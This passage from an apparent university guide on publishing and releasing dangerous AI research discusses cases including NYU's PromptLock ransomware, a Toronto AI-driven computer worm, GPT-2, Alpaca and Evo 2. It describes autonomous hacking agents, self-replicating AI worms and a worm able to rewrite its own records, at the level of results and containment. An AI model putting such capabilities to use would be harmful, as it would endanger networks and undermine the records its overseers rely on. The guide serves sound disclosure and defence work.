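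During testing, the team uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malicious code and that security companies search for new threats. The team had not clearly marked the file as academic work, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. ThaiCERT's *PromptLock* (2025) reported that the security company ESET found the file there on 25 August. A day later, ESET announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock.

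Later reports sometimes make ESET sound more careless than it was. CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* says the company claimed to have found the ransomware "in the wild", meaning in use outside a laboratory. But ThaiCERT's notice of 28 August had already reported ESET's view that the code was probably a proof of concept. Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025) says ESET had not seen it used in attacks, though it considered the threat real. ESET was wrong about who had made the file and why.

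The NYU researchers then contacted ESET and pointed to their new paper, according to SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real*. NYU says ESET learned the truth two days after its announcement, while Security Boulevard reports that the contact came the following week. ESET published a correction on X (The Hacker News, 2025). An NYU spokesperson gave Tom's Hardware the same explanation, saying that ESET had picked up a sample the team had uploaded to VirusTotal (*AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project*).

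The accidental release seems to have done little direct damage because, according to iTnews, the prototype did not work outside the laboratory. But the team lost control of when and how the public heard about its research, and security staff elsewhere had to consider a criminal threat that didn't exist.

A university should treat an upload to a public scanning service as a release. The team should first check whether it can scan the file offline, using ordinary antivirus software on an isolated machine. If it needs the public service, it should put the university's name and a contact address inside the file and tell the main security companies about the upload beforehand. These details might affect whether a scanner flags the file, so a team measuring detection may have to rely on the advance notice alone.

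A label also does not stop a criminal from copying the code. The team should therefore build any sample so that it runs only on the laboratory's machines. The team should also record each file's digital fingerprint, a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents, and give the list of fingerprints to IT security. If a security company then announces a new threat, the university can check within minutes whether the file involved came from its laboratory.

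## Deciding what findings to publish and what to withhold

A research team that plans ahead can choose which parts of a result to publish, which to withhold, and whom to tell first. The New York University team never got to choose how the public would hear about its ransomware. Publishing nothing, as the Zurich researchers eventually decided to do, is seldom necessary when the worry is that readers will misuse a finding.

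### Four layers of a result

A finding about a dangerous AI system usually has four layers, and a team can publish or withhold each separately. The table illustrates these layers with the hypothetical hacking agent that attacks twelve laboratory machines.

| Layer | What the team might publish | Who gains most from it |
|---|---|---|
| That something is possible | An agent can break into a small network without human help. | Defenders who thought it couldn't, and skilled attackers who now know that the idea is worth trying |
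| How well it works | The agent took over seven of the twelve machines and usually failed on those with current updates. | Anyone who has to decide how urgently to act |
| The method | The model, the tools and the way the agent plans an attack | Researchers who want to repeat the work, and attackers who could build such an agent but not design one |
| The working code | Files that run as they are | Researchers who want to test defences, and attackers with little skill |

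In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) divide research outputs more finely and point out that each kind helps different people. An expert can often rebuild a program from a good description, so publishing the code mainly helps less capable attackers. A trained model mainly helps people who can't afford to train their own. The attackers who gain most from any publication are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone".

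The layers matter because each one lets more people use an attack. Suppose 1,000 people want to use a new kind of attack. Ten could invent it themselves, 30 could build it once they knew it worked, 100 could build it from a full description, and 700 could run finished code. Announcing that the attack is possible would let 20 more people use it, publishing the method another 70, and publishing the code another 600. Nobody knows the real numbers for any attack, but publishing the code will often make the largest difference, and most organisations don't need the code to protect themselves.

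The team should decide what the paper will contain before it plans the release of any code or model, because a careful release plan is of little use if the paper already reveals the information the plan is meant to withhold.

### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publishing a piece of dangerous research will increase or reduce misuse. Their answer depends on several factors, which a university can consider one at a time.

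A paper gives attackers little if they would have discovered the same thing themselves or learned it from other attackers. Researchers often also argue that a rival group is about to publish the same finding. Shevlane and Dafoe think a team should disregard this argument and ask what decision it would want the whole field to make, since otherwise every group could use the others as an excuse to publish. They also warn against considering only the most capable attackers, because many weaker groups might need the paper even if a government's hackers would not.

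Defenders may also already know about a weakness, in which case warning them adds little. A warning is most useful when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody has noticed the one being reported.

Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. Some papers contain everything they need, while others are only a start, and attackers must also have money, equipment and experience. Research meant for defence can help attackers too, because the design of a detector shows them what to avoid.

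Publication helps defenders most when it brings more people to work on the problem and when a fix exists. A small change can remove some weaknesses, but others are part of how the system works. Detection is not always enough. University of Washington researchers built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, partly to help others learn to detect them. When they removed the articles that their detector had caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many such articles.

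A fix also has to reach the people who need it. A website's owner can fix a flaw for every visitor at once, but if millions of people each have to replace a lock or change a habit, many never will.

All these factors matter more when the possible harm is greater. A flaw in a service that billions of people use deserves more thought than one in a small website.

The framework helps organise a discussion but won't produce a score. Shevlane and Dafoe say researchers still need to work out how to measure and weigh the factors. They also limit it to deliberate misuse and leave out other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and economic growth. A team could therefore conclude that a paper will help attackers slightly more than defenders and still have good reason to publish it.

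### Why software and biology can come out differently

Programs contain many flaws, and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery, so an attacker may well find the same flaw independently. The company responsible can often write a patch within weeks, which removes the flaw completely and reaches most users through automatic updates. For these reasons, Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publishing a software flaw often improves security, provided the company has had time to prepare the patch.

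Software flaws can usually be fixed with an update, but there is no such quick fix once someone publishes a way to make a virus more dangerous. A vaccine takes time to develop and deliver, and some viruses, such as HIV, still have none. Fewer attackers could have discovered the method themselves than could have found a software flaw, so publishing it may help attackers more. Publication can be easier to justify if doctors could have an effective treatment within a reasonable time.

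Findings are also harder to separate from methods in biology. The statement that a particular genetic change makes a virus spread more easily is both the finding and a large part of the method.

Computer scientists can go wrong by applying the disclosure habits of software security to problems that have no patch. In 2003, a researcher with a computer security background published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which was expensive and inconvenient. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, although publishing such flaws was normal in his own field.

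Many uses of AI are more like the master key than a software flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people trust familiar voices, and no software company can patch that. A system that checked every call for fake voices might have to monitor private conversations and would sometimes flag real people. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of AI cases. They were writing in 2020, mostly about false text, images and voices. An AI system that attacks computers is a mixed case, because its victims can patch some of the weaknesses it uses.

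### The Toronto worm study

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., June 2026) reported that a small, free AI model could drive a computer worm. Earlier worms, such as WannaCry in 2017, exploited a fixed set of flaws, so patching those flaws stopped them. The Toronto team's worm worked out a separate attack for each machine. Earlier evaluators had mostly dismissed small open-weight models as too weak for this, and the team wanted to know whether they were right.

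The researchers built a mock company network of 33 virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, and isolated it from the internet. Every machine had at least one weakness, and none ran security software. In each of 15 trials, the team released the worm from a single machine and let it run for seven days without help.

On average, the worm gained administrator-level control of 23.1 machines and put working copies of itself on 20.4. It took about five days to reach half the network. Only 44% of its attempts to break in succeeded, but its copies continued to attack.

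The evidence that the worm can spread is stronger than the evidence that it can sustain itself. Guan and colleagues say it can sustain itself by running its AI model on the machines it takes over. The main runs did not test this, because the team had only 30 chips and the copies shared a pool of the laboratory's chips. In a separate test, the worm succeeded in setting up its own model in 69% of 32 attempts.

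Press reports also exaggerated the results slightly. TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* reported that the worm had exploited 73.8% of the network, and Goldman wrote "nearly three-quarters". Both followed the paper's introduction, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. Dividing 23.1 by 31.3, the average number of weaknesses the worm correctly identified in each run, gives 73.8%. The Hacker News came closer when it described the result as roughly three-quarters of the machines the worm "actively targeted".

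The introduction reports that 61.8% of machines received copies (20.4 out of 33), so its two percentages have different denominators. A press officer should say that the worm broke into 70% of the network and copied itself to 62%. It is more important to add that the network was deliberately vulnerable, because neither figure can be used to predict what would happen in a company with working defences.

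### What the team withheld and whom it told

Guan and colleagues published their finding that such a worm is possible, along with detailed figures on how well it worked. They described only part of the method. According to Help Net Security, they withheld the agent's reasoning architecture, its full set of tools and the name of the model. They are not releasing the worm's code to the public, but they plan to release the test network so other researchers can try out defences on it.

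The team had also limited the danger while building the worm by giving it no means of hiding, since the experiment did not need any. Leaving out dangerous features that an experiment doesn't need is a good precaution for any laboratory, because anyone who steals the code won't get them.

The editing was less thorough in hiding the model's identity. The paper omits the model's name but gives its release year and hardware requirements, which shortens the list of candidates. A team that withholds a detail should check whether readers can work it out from what remains.

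Before publishing, the researchers consulted several university offices and told several Canadian government bodies about the threat. The ethics statement does not name these government bodies. U of T Engineering News describes them as national science, security and defence bodies and says the team asked them how to release the information responsibly.

The researchers themselves concluded that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks. Nicolas Papernot, who supervised the project, also coordinated the risk assessment with the university and the government and wrote the ethics statement. The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer 'worms' with AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that David Lie, a Toronto computer scientist outside the team, reviewed the paper. Academic peer review was still under way when the paper appeared.

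This was more consultation than most papers receive, and Guan and colleagues say that new processes had to be designed for it. But an outsider can't tell from the ethics statement whether anyone consulted could have blocked publication. Part of the funding came from a grant in partnership with Canada's defence research agency and ServiceNow, a software company that employs a co-author. These ties make it more useful to know whether anyone unconnected to the project read the full version.

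Lie called the study a "wake-up call" in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*. Gary McGraw, who runs an AI security nonprofit, told Goldman that it was "bigger than Mythos", the Anthropic model that had alarmed security staff that spring. The sceptics mostly questioned how much the result meant outside the laboratory. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' defences, told Goldman that real companies have monitoring and barriers that could change the outcome dramatically. Dan Lahav, who heads the security company Irregular, told The New York Times that AI systems are clumsy and do strange things that can trigger defences.

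If the sceptics are right, the paper gives attackers less than it seems to, but the warning is less urgent too.

### Applying the factors to the worm

Guan and colleagues argue mainly that attackers would build such a worm anyway. On the laboratory's website, they say similar research is "likely underway elsewhere", including among criminal and state hackers. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence that anyone has built an equivalent worm. The Hacker News cites real attacks that come close. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that its Claude Code tool had carried out 80–90% of an espionage operation, and Google reported in May 2026 that some malicious programs now generate their own commands as they run.

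In March 2026, researchers from five universities in China and Singapore described ClawWorm, a similar worm that spreads between AI agents, and put up a public project site, according to iTnews' *Researchers build self-replicating AI worm with BYO LLM*. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, the Toronto team should not treat this as permission to publish everything. The two worms also differ in what they attack: ClawWorm targets a particular kind of agent software, while the Toronto worm targets ordinary computers.

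A further difficulty with the team's argument is that the more surprising a result is, the more its mere announcement can help an attacker. If experts really believed that small models were too weak to drive a worm, some attackers probably believed it too, and the paper showed both groups that they were wrong.

Few attackers could use the published version directly. Building such a worm still takes technical expertise, according to U of T Engineering News, and much of the small model's reliability came from the withheld tools. The paper probably most helps people who can write attack software, because it shows them which approach is worth pursuing. Publishing the code would have helped many more people.

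The biggest weakness in the case for publishing is the lack of a quick fix. Papernot told The New York Times that no single software fix protects a device from the worm, so the usual argument for disclosing a software flaw doesn't apply. Each organisation has to patch many flaws quickly, strengthen passwords and divide its network itself so that an intruder can't reach every machine. Most have known for years that they should do this. Ari Herbert-Voss, who runs an AI security company, told Goldman that most organisations already have more weaknesses than they can realistically deal with.

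A dramatic warning may still help security staff get funding. McGraw thinks that most of them know what to do but lack the money. The study also matters for policy, because a government that relied on AI companies to block misuse would have no protection against this worm, which uses a free model on hijacked computers. Officials need to know that the worm is possible and roughly how well it works, but they don't need the method.

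On this evidence, the team was right to publish the finding and the performance figures and to withhold the code. The decision to describe the method is less clear-cut. The public paper covers the general design at some length, and other researchers need some of that description to judge whether the result is real. A university reviewing a similar paper should go through the method section by section and ask the authors which claim each passage supports.

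### The case for openness

Other researchers can't properly check a result if they can't repeat it. Readers could find the mismatch behind the 73.8% figure because Guan and colleagues published the averages. Outsiders can't look for a similar error in code that only the team has seen. Supporters of withholding can reasonably reply that selected researchers may check the code in confidence, if the university arranges it. iTnews reported that Toronto had established a vetting process for this purpose, but Guan and colleagues described it as still being set up.

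Defenders also need details to prepare. A security company can write better alarms if it knows what traces an attack leaves, and it doesn't need a copy of the worm to do this. This is a reason to publish the traces, as the Toronto team did. But the team warns that a real attacker could design a worm that leaves fewer traces, so defenders who rely on the published ones may think they are safer than they are.

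Withholding findings also invites suspicion of hype. Calling a result too dangerous to publish is good publicity, and the claim can be wrong without anyone finding out. The suspicion is sometimes fair, and the best response is to publish everything that would give readers reason to doubt the claim. The Toronto paper states that every machine was vulnerable, that more than half of the attempts failed, and that the main runs used shared chips. A press release should include such limits too.

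The objection that withholding creates unequal access is harder to answer. Government bodies and well-connected laboratories can hear about findings early and ask for the code, while a hospital in a poor country or a researcher at an unknown college can't. Lie made a related point to The New York Times about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had at first shared with about 40 organisations. He said broader distribution was ultimately "the way to go", so that more people could use the model to fix weaknesses.

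Vetting can reduce the inequality if the university judges applicants by their purpose and security arrangements instead of their employer's fame. The university should publish its criteria, answer within a fixed time and give reasons for any refusal. Some unfairness will remain, because a small college may not be able to afford an isolated network.

Openness also helps universities act as a "transparency bridge" between companies, governments and the public, a role Papernot told Adina Bresge of U of T News they can play, in *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models* (2026). They can't do this well if they ask companies for evidence but expect the public to take university results on trust.

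### The case for caution

A team can release a withheld method later but can't recall it once it is published, which is a strong reason to hold back code when the team is unsure. It is a weaker reason to delay a warning, because defenders can't recover the lost preparation time. The team can often address both concerns by publishing the warning early and deciding about the code later.

Withholding details also gives imitators less help. Shevlane and Dafoe note that even publishing without code often leads to further work that makes the idea easier to use. Other researchers may rebuild the system to show that they can, then post their version. The original team can't prevent this, but it can contact the groups likely to attempt it and explain why it withheld the details.

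Withholding a method may be useful even if it only delays attackers, since a year may give many organisations time to replace old machines and fix weak passwords. Supporters of openness argue that secrecy protects nobody for long. As models improve, an attacker may need less and less of the withheld method, and one day a free model may be able to supply it. This is a reason to give every decision to withhold an expiry date.

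Withholding findings can also harm the researchers. Reviewers may mark down a paper that they can't fully assess, and a doctoral student may need the withheld chapter to graduate. The university should let thesis examiners read the complete version in confidence and accept a shortened version for the public library, so that students aren't held back by a precaution that protects everyone else.

### Who may order a researcher to withhold

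Principal investigators normally decide what to publish, and academic freedom protects that choice. A university that can suppress a dangerous finding can also suppress one that embarrasses a donor or its own hospital, and outsiders would not be able to tell which it had done.

Several other people can still influence the decision.

| Who | What they can require | Where the power stops |
|---|---|---|
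| Co-authors | Changes before they agree to put their names to the paper | They may be unable to stop the others from publishing separately |
| University | Conditions that the team accepted before the project began; limits on the use of its computers, website and press office | Has no authority over co-authors elsewhere |
| Funder | Limits on sharing, if the grant terms allow them | Covers only the work it pays for |
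| Corporate sponsor | A short delay to protect patents or its own secrets | Should have no veto, and has only the rights in the contract |
| Government | Secrecy or export restrictions where a law provides for them | Anything else is advice, which the team may decline |
| Journal or conference | Changes to the paper, or rejection | Can't stop the authors from posting it elsewhere |

The Toronto paper has authors at two universities, a research institute and a company. If the University of Toronto had ordered the team to withhold the method, the order would not have bound the co-author at Cambridge. A university that wants a say in publication should therefore get every institution to agree before the work starts, and record in the agreement who holds copies of the code.

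Advance agreement is also easier to reconcile with academic freedom than an order issued when the research is finished. The societal-risk panel can require a team, as a condition of clearance, to show it the method and code before releasing them. Researchers who dislike the condition can change the project before they have lost any work.

Sometimes no agreement will cover a dangerous result because nobody expected it. For such cases, a university could let the official who decides on flagged projects order a team to withhold parts of the method or code. The official could do this only if publishing those parts would create a serious risk to outsiders and withholding less would not reduce the risk enough. The order should lapse after six months unless the official renews it with new reasons. The researcher should receive the reasons in writing and be able to appeal to someone from another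 university.

The rule should not allow the university to hide the finding itself, except for a short delay while someone repairs a flaw. Researchers should always be free to publish what they found in general terms, how well it works, and the fact that the university has ordered them to withhold the rest. In biology, the general terms may have to be quite vague. If researchers can disclose the order, other people can question it, and a university with a bad reason is less likely to issue one.

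Before the team shares any withheld file, the research office should check the export rules again.

### How reviewers can check what readers can't see

Papernot told Bresge that companies could in principle use cryptography to prove facts about their systems without revealing trade secrets, but the methods are still too expensive to use at scale. A university that withholds a result has the same problem of proving facts about it without revealing it, so for now it needs people whom both sides trust.

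The simplest arrangement is to give peer reviewers the complete paper in confidence. This lets them judge the method, but a description can't show that the program did what the authors say. Sharing the paper this way also puts sensitive files on volunteers' personal computers. For dangerous code, a reviewer should watch a run, either at the laboratory or through a connection to a machine it controls. The reviewer should choose the settings, so that the team can't prepare a single successful demonstration.

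Repeating a whole study like Toronto's would take months of machine time. A reviewer can examine the raw records of a few runs instead. If three of the 15 runs contained a serious error, a reviewer who picked four at random would have about a 64% chance of including at least one of them, but would still have to recognise the error.

Reviewers should also ask whether the system could have affected its own records. The Toronto worm could rewrite its own program, so its logs were not reliable evidence. Guan and colleagues therefore used a separate program to probe each machine and reported a result only when the logs and the probe agreed. A confidential reviewer could ask to see both the logs and the probe results.

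At least one reviewer should come from outside the university and its funders, and the paper should either name that person or state their expertise and what they checked. Readers can follow up a specific statement such as "A security researcher from another university watched two runs and read the full code," whereas they learn almost nothing from "Independent experts reviewed this work."

Guan and colleagues also recommend that experts review the containment plan separately from the scientific results. This makes sense because a reviewer who can judge whether a worm is new may know little about isolating one. They also call for shared standards on what to withhold. Until those exist, each team should give reviewers a list of every cut and the reason for it, so that they can more easily spot a cut that hides a weak result.

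### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Most students will go through coordinated disclosure only once, so the university should name one person in IT security who knows how to do it.

1. Stop the finding from spreading. The team should check its shared folders, conference abstracts, talks and public code pages, and list everyone who has a copy.
2. Confirm it. A second member of the team should repeat the result in the contained set-up, because a false alarm wastes other people's time.
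3. Work out who can fix it. For a flaw in one product, this is the company or volunteer group that maintains it. If many products share the flaw, a national computer emergency response team can contact their makers together.
4. Send a private report. It should contain enough detail for the recipient to reproduce the problem, and it should go through a secure channel to the recipient's security contact. The team should never test the flaw on the recipient's live systems to make its point.
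5. Propose a publication date. One researcher whom Shevlane and Dafoe interviewed put the usual delay for software flaws at around a month, though many security teams allow up to 90 days. The university should not sign an agreement that lets a company postpone the date indefinitely.
6. Prepare the public version while the recipient works on the fix. The team should decide on each of the four layers and then ask a skilled colleague to try to rebuild the attack from the draft. If the colleague succeeds within a few days, the draft contains too much.
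7. Adjust the date if the facts change. A recipient who is making real progress may deserve a few more weeks. If criminals are already using the flaw, the team should warn users sooner, even without a complete fix.
8. Publish with advice. The paper or an accompanying notice should tell people what to install or change, and should state what the team has withheld and how qualified researchers can ask for it.
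9. Set a date to look at the withheld material again.

The Toronto team had no single company to notify, because its worm used known weaknesses in many products. The team instead told government bodies, which could at least prepare warnings. A team that finds a new way to manipulate people on a social network should start with the company that runs the network. A team whose model designs dangerous proteins should talk to its funder and to the firms that screen orders for synthetic DNA.

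If a recipient doesn't answer, the team should try a second contact and then a national response team before publishing. The team should record each attempt, because the recipient may later complain that nobody warned them.

The team should set a date within a year to review withheld material. If a fix has reached most users by then, the team can probably publish more of the method. If attackers already have an equivalent tool, keeping the details from defenders no longer protects anyone, so the team should at least share the details with them.

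## Releasing code, data and models in stages

A team that leaves its code out of a paper can still let a few people use the system, then add more as the team learns how they use it. Offering access through a website before releasing any files matters because a university can close the website in minutes but can't delete files that people have already downloaded.

The steps below adapt the six-level scale in Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023): fully closed, staged release, a website that the developer hosts, access through an API (an interface that lets other people's programs send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. More open systems are easier for outsiders to study, but their risks are harder for the developer to control. Staged release is a way of moving between the other levels, so a university can work with five steps.

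| Step | What the university can monitor | What it can change or withdraw | What it costs to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Every run | Everything | Containment and staff time |
| Hosted demonstration, open to anyone | Every request and answer, but not what people do with the answers | Filters, usage limits and the model; it can close the page at once | Computing for as long as the page is open, and someone to watch it |
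| Structured access for vetted users | Who makes each request, and for which project | One user's access or everyone's | The same computing, plus vetting, agreements and support |
| Gated download, for approved people | Who received a copy, and little else | It can refuse new requests and ask for deletion, but can't check that anyone complied | Vetting and agreements, and lawyers if someone breaks the terms |
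| Open weights | Download counts and whatever users make public | Only its own page; it can post a corrected version, which people may ignore | Very little |

Computing is often affordable. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* gives a price of $28 an hour for a machine with eight H100 chips, or $3.50 per chip. At that rate, a one-chip demonstration costs $2,520 for 30 days if it runs day and night, or $560 for four weeks at 40 hours a week. Rental prices change quickly, so the team should get a current quote.

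The team should choose a separate step for each part of the system. Solaiman distinguishes between the model, material that helps others analyse its risks (such as test results), and material that helps them rebuild it (such as training code). A group with a hacking agent could publish its test network and results, host the agent, and keep the training code private.

A university can lose control of what it releases earlier than it planned. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened. Approved users can also pass on a file or share a password. Solaiman still thinks that restricting access creates a useful barrier, but licences are difficult to enforce once people run a model on their own machines. A university should approve a restricted download only if it could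 accept the file becoming public.

### GPT-2, released over nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. It feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate abuse, so it released the smallest version first. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, give the timetable:

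| Month in 2019 | Size released | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper and a blog post |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, to help people build detectors |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the report |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report; OpenAI also released the code of a better detector |

Between releases, OpenAI and four university partners studied what the models could do. Cornell researchers found that readers judged hand-picked fake news stories from the 355-million version credible about 66% of the time. Stories from the two larger versions scored about 75%, close to the score for real New York Times articles. A follow-up without hand-picking found a smaller difference between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million ones. This suggested that the full model would add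 less to what people already had, which was useful evidence for the last release decision.

Less reassuringly, researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that GPT-2, when trained further on extremist writing, could produce text consistent with the ideology. The extra training also made the text harder for an existing detector to catch. OpenAI's first simple detector correctly classified 88% of samples for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest. Guessing would score 50%. By November, a better detector reached about 95% on the largest model.

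OpenAI also watched public forums for signs of misuse. It found some discussion, which it attributed to press coverage of the launch, but little evidence that anyone was acting on it. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this method could miss skilled criminals and governments.

### Did the delay matter?

Critics at the time called the staged release a publicity stunt and a break with academic norms. Jack Clark, who worked on the release, came to agree with some of the criticism. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) wrote that all the misuses OpenAI had listed happened, but mostly much later and with far better systems. OpenAI had imagined attackers as capable as itself, but misuse became widespread only once there were tools that anyone could operate.

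Clark also suspects that the slow release encouraged people to build copies. The best evidence comes from two master's students at Brown University, who had no experience with language models. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated that training their copy of the largest version cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. They released it before OpenAI released the original, arguing that many others could do the same and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text.

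Clark's other examples are weaker. He includes Grover, the University of Washington's fake-news model, among the systems that people built and released in reaction to OpenAI's caution. But the 2019 report, which he co-wrote, praised Grover's developers for taking a similarly cautious, incremental approach.

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also built a copy. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he announced that he would release it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. According to Solaiman and colleagues, he changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The delay led another group to publish a copy, but it also gave researchers time to talk Leahy out of releasing his.

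Nobody can tell whether misuse stayed low because OpenAI waited or because GPT-2 was not good enough to be worth misusing, though Clark's account makes the latter more likely. Research done during the nine months helped later decisions, but waiting could not give OpenAI lasting control. Clark estimates that training such a model cost about $50,000 in 2019 and $250 in 2024. One expert who actually tried it spent $672, the figure in the Tom's Hardware headline. A university should assume that its own head start will shrink too, and plan what it wants to learn before that happens.

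### Alpaca: closing the demonstration

In March 2023, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, a small model that follows written instructions and cost less than $600 to make (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, *Alpaca*, 2023). They spent less than $500 having text-davinci-003, a closed OpenAI model, write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. They then fine-tuned a version of Meta's LLaMA model on these examples, which took three hours and less than $100 of computing.

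The five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and the OpenAI model without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and OpenAI's 89 times. The test was small and run by the people who had built Alpaca, and they reported that Alpaca seemed especially prone to making things up. Even so, they had imitated much of a closed model's behaviour by collecting its answers. A university that hosts a system should therefore limit how many requests each user can make and watch for anyone who gathers answers in bulk.

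The Alpaca team published its training recipe and data on 13 March and opened a public demonstration. It intended to release the weights later and had asked Meta for guidance. The demonstration filtered content and watermarked its output with a hidden pattern that lets others detect, with some probability, that the text came from Alpaca.

The team closed the demonstration on 21 March, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). Taori and colleagues said that it had mostly served its purpose of sharing the research, and cited hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters". In the headline of *That Was Fast*, AI Business attributed the closure to hallucination, or invented facts, which the team did not mention in its statement. Gizmodo noted that nobody had explained exactly what went wrong.

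Closing the page stopped Stanford from producing harmful text for casual visitors, which was a good reason to do it. But it did not affect people who already had the dataset and fine-tuning code, and AI Business reported that both were still available to download. It also removed the version with the filter and watermark, while anyone with a copy of LLaMA and about $100 could still train one without them. They might not need a large computer to run it. Willison (2023), in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, reported that by launch day people had LLaMA running, very slowly, on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer.

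Taori and colleagues had foreseen most of this. They wrote that users could get round the safeguards by training their own models, and argued that the recipe was so simple that releasing the data, code and weights would add little risk. If they were right, publishing the recipe was the decision that mattered, and they made it before they had learned anything from the demonstration. A university that wants to learn from a demonstration should run it first, then decide whether to release the recipe and data.

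### Evo 2: leaving dangerous data out

A team can also make a model less dangerous before anyone receives it. Evo 2 is a model that analyses and writes DNA sequences. The Arc Institute, a biology research institute, built it with the chip company NVIDIA and researchers from Stanford and other universities. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, the team released a hosted interface with the preprint on 19 February 2025 and shared the code, weights and training data. The team went more or less directly to the last step of a staged release.

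The team's main precaution was to leave out of the training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, which are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including plants, animals and people. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, an update from 2026, reports that this made the model worse at predictions about human viruses. When testers tried to make it generate proteins from disease-causing viruses, the results were "effectively random".

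These are the developers' own tests, and they describe the model as released. Later work found that such exclusions are not durable, because people with the weights can restore some of the missing ability by training the model on more data. *The time window before biological AI spreads* recommends that pre-release evaluations of biological models account for what extra data could add. A university's dual-use committee should likewise assess both the model the team trained and what others could turn it into.

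A restriction on a hosted system is easier to repair than one on a released model. The web server for AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, refuses certain viral proteins, according to *Protein Set Transformer*, a paper on a model of viral genomes. The server's operator can change the list of refused proteins overnight. Arc can't change the copies of Evo 2 that other people hold. In the model's first year, users downloaded it over 88,000 times from GitHub and made 380 "forks", or copies they can develop separately. There were more than 100,000 further downloads from Hugging Face.

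Openness also brought benefits that a vetting committee might not have predicted. One group used Evo 2 to study genetic risk for Alzheimer's disease. Another made a compact version for studying how DNA folds, cutting the time and memory needed by a factor of 500. Smaller versions let more laboratories do the work, but they also make the technology's use harder to monitor.

### When to move to the next step

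The passing of time is a poor reason to widen access. Clark regrets that OpenAI ran too few experiments to support its list of possible misuses, so outsiders had little reason to trust its reasoning. A university should give each step a question to answer, and move on only when:

- the team has answered that question in writing
- someone outside the team has tried to defeat the controls planned for the next step
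- enough people have used the system for a lack of incidents to mean something
- the team has compared the system with what anyone can already download
- the people who need to defend themselves have had time to act.

The third condition is easy to overestimate. If one user in 200 would misuse a system, a trial with 50 users has only a 22% chance of including one. The team would need about 600 users for a 95% chance, and would still have to notice the misuse. A small trial can show that the filters and alarms work, but not that the public will behave well.

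### Worked example: the hacking agent

Suppose the group with the hacking agent finishes its laboratory tests in January 2027, and the agent takes over seven of the twelve test machines on average. Before the project began, the group agreed with the societal-risk panel to release the agent only on the following terms.

| Step | Conditions | Who decides, and by when | If nobody decides in time | What reverses it |
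|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Isolated network, named users, complete logs | The panel has already cleared it | Not applicable | Any of the written stopping conditions |
| Hosted demonstration | Visitors choose from ten preset attacks on the laboratory's machines and can't type instructions. An outside tester has failed to make the agent reach any other machine. | Principal investigator and IT security, 1 March 2027 | It opens, if the tester has signed | Any contact with an outside address; IT security closes the page the same hour |
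| Structured access | Up to ten outside groups test defences on the university's network and can't copy the agent. The demonstration has run for a month without a serious incident. | The official who decides on flagged projects, 1 June 2027 | It opens, if IT security confirms the conditions | A breach suspends that user; a failure of isolation suspends everyone |
| Gated download | Recipients have isolated networks, and a freely available agent does almost as well | The same official, with a written opinion from an outside specialist, 1 December 2027 | The answer is no | The university stops new downloads and asks for deletion, but copies may survive |
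| Open weights and code | The outside specialist finds that the agent gives attackers little they don't already have | The same official and specialist, 1 June 2028 | The answer is no | Nothing; the university can only take down its own page and warn people |

If an official doesn't reply by the deadline, a default decision applies, so the official can't block the team indefinitely. The team may then take the two steps that the university can undo, once someone has checked the conditions, but not the two that it can't undo. The team may appeal that refusal at once to someone from another university. These defaults apply because the team accepted them in advance. They don't replace the six-month limit on an order to withhold a finished result.

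The comparison with free agents needs more than one trial. Suppose that over ten runs each, the university's agent averages 7.0 machines taken over and the best free agent averages 6.6. If results typically vary by about two machines from run to run, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the true gap could also be as large as two machines. Forty runs each would lower that upper limit to about 1.3. If the best free agent instead averages only three machines, the team should keep its own agent behind structured access and repeat the comparison every six months.

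Before anyone outside the university gets access, the research office should repeat its legal checks, because release can change which rules apply.

### What staged release costs

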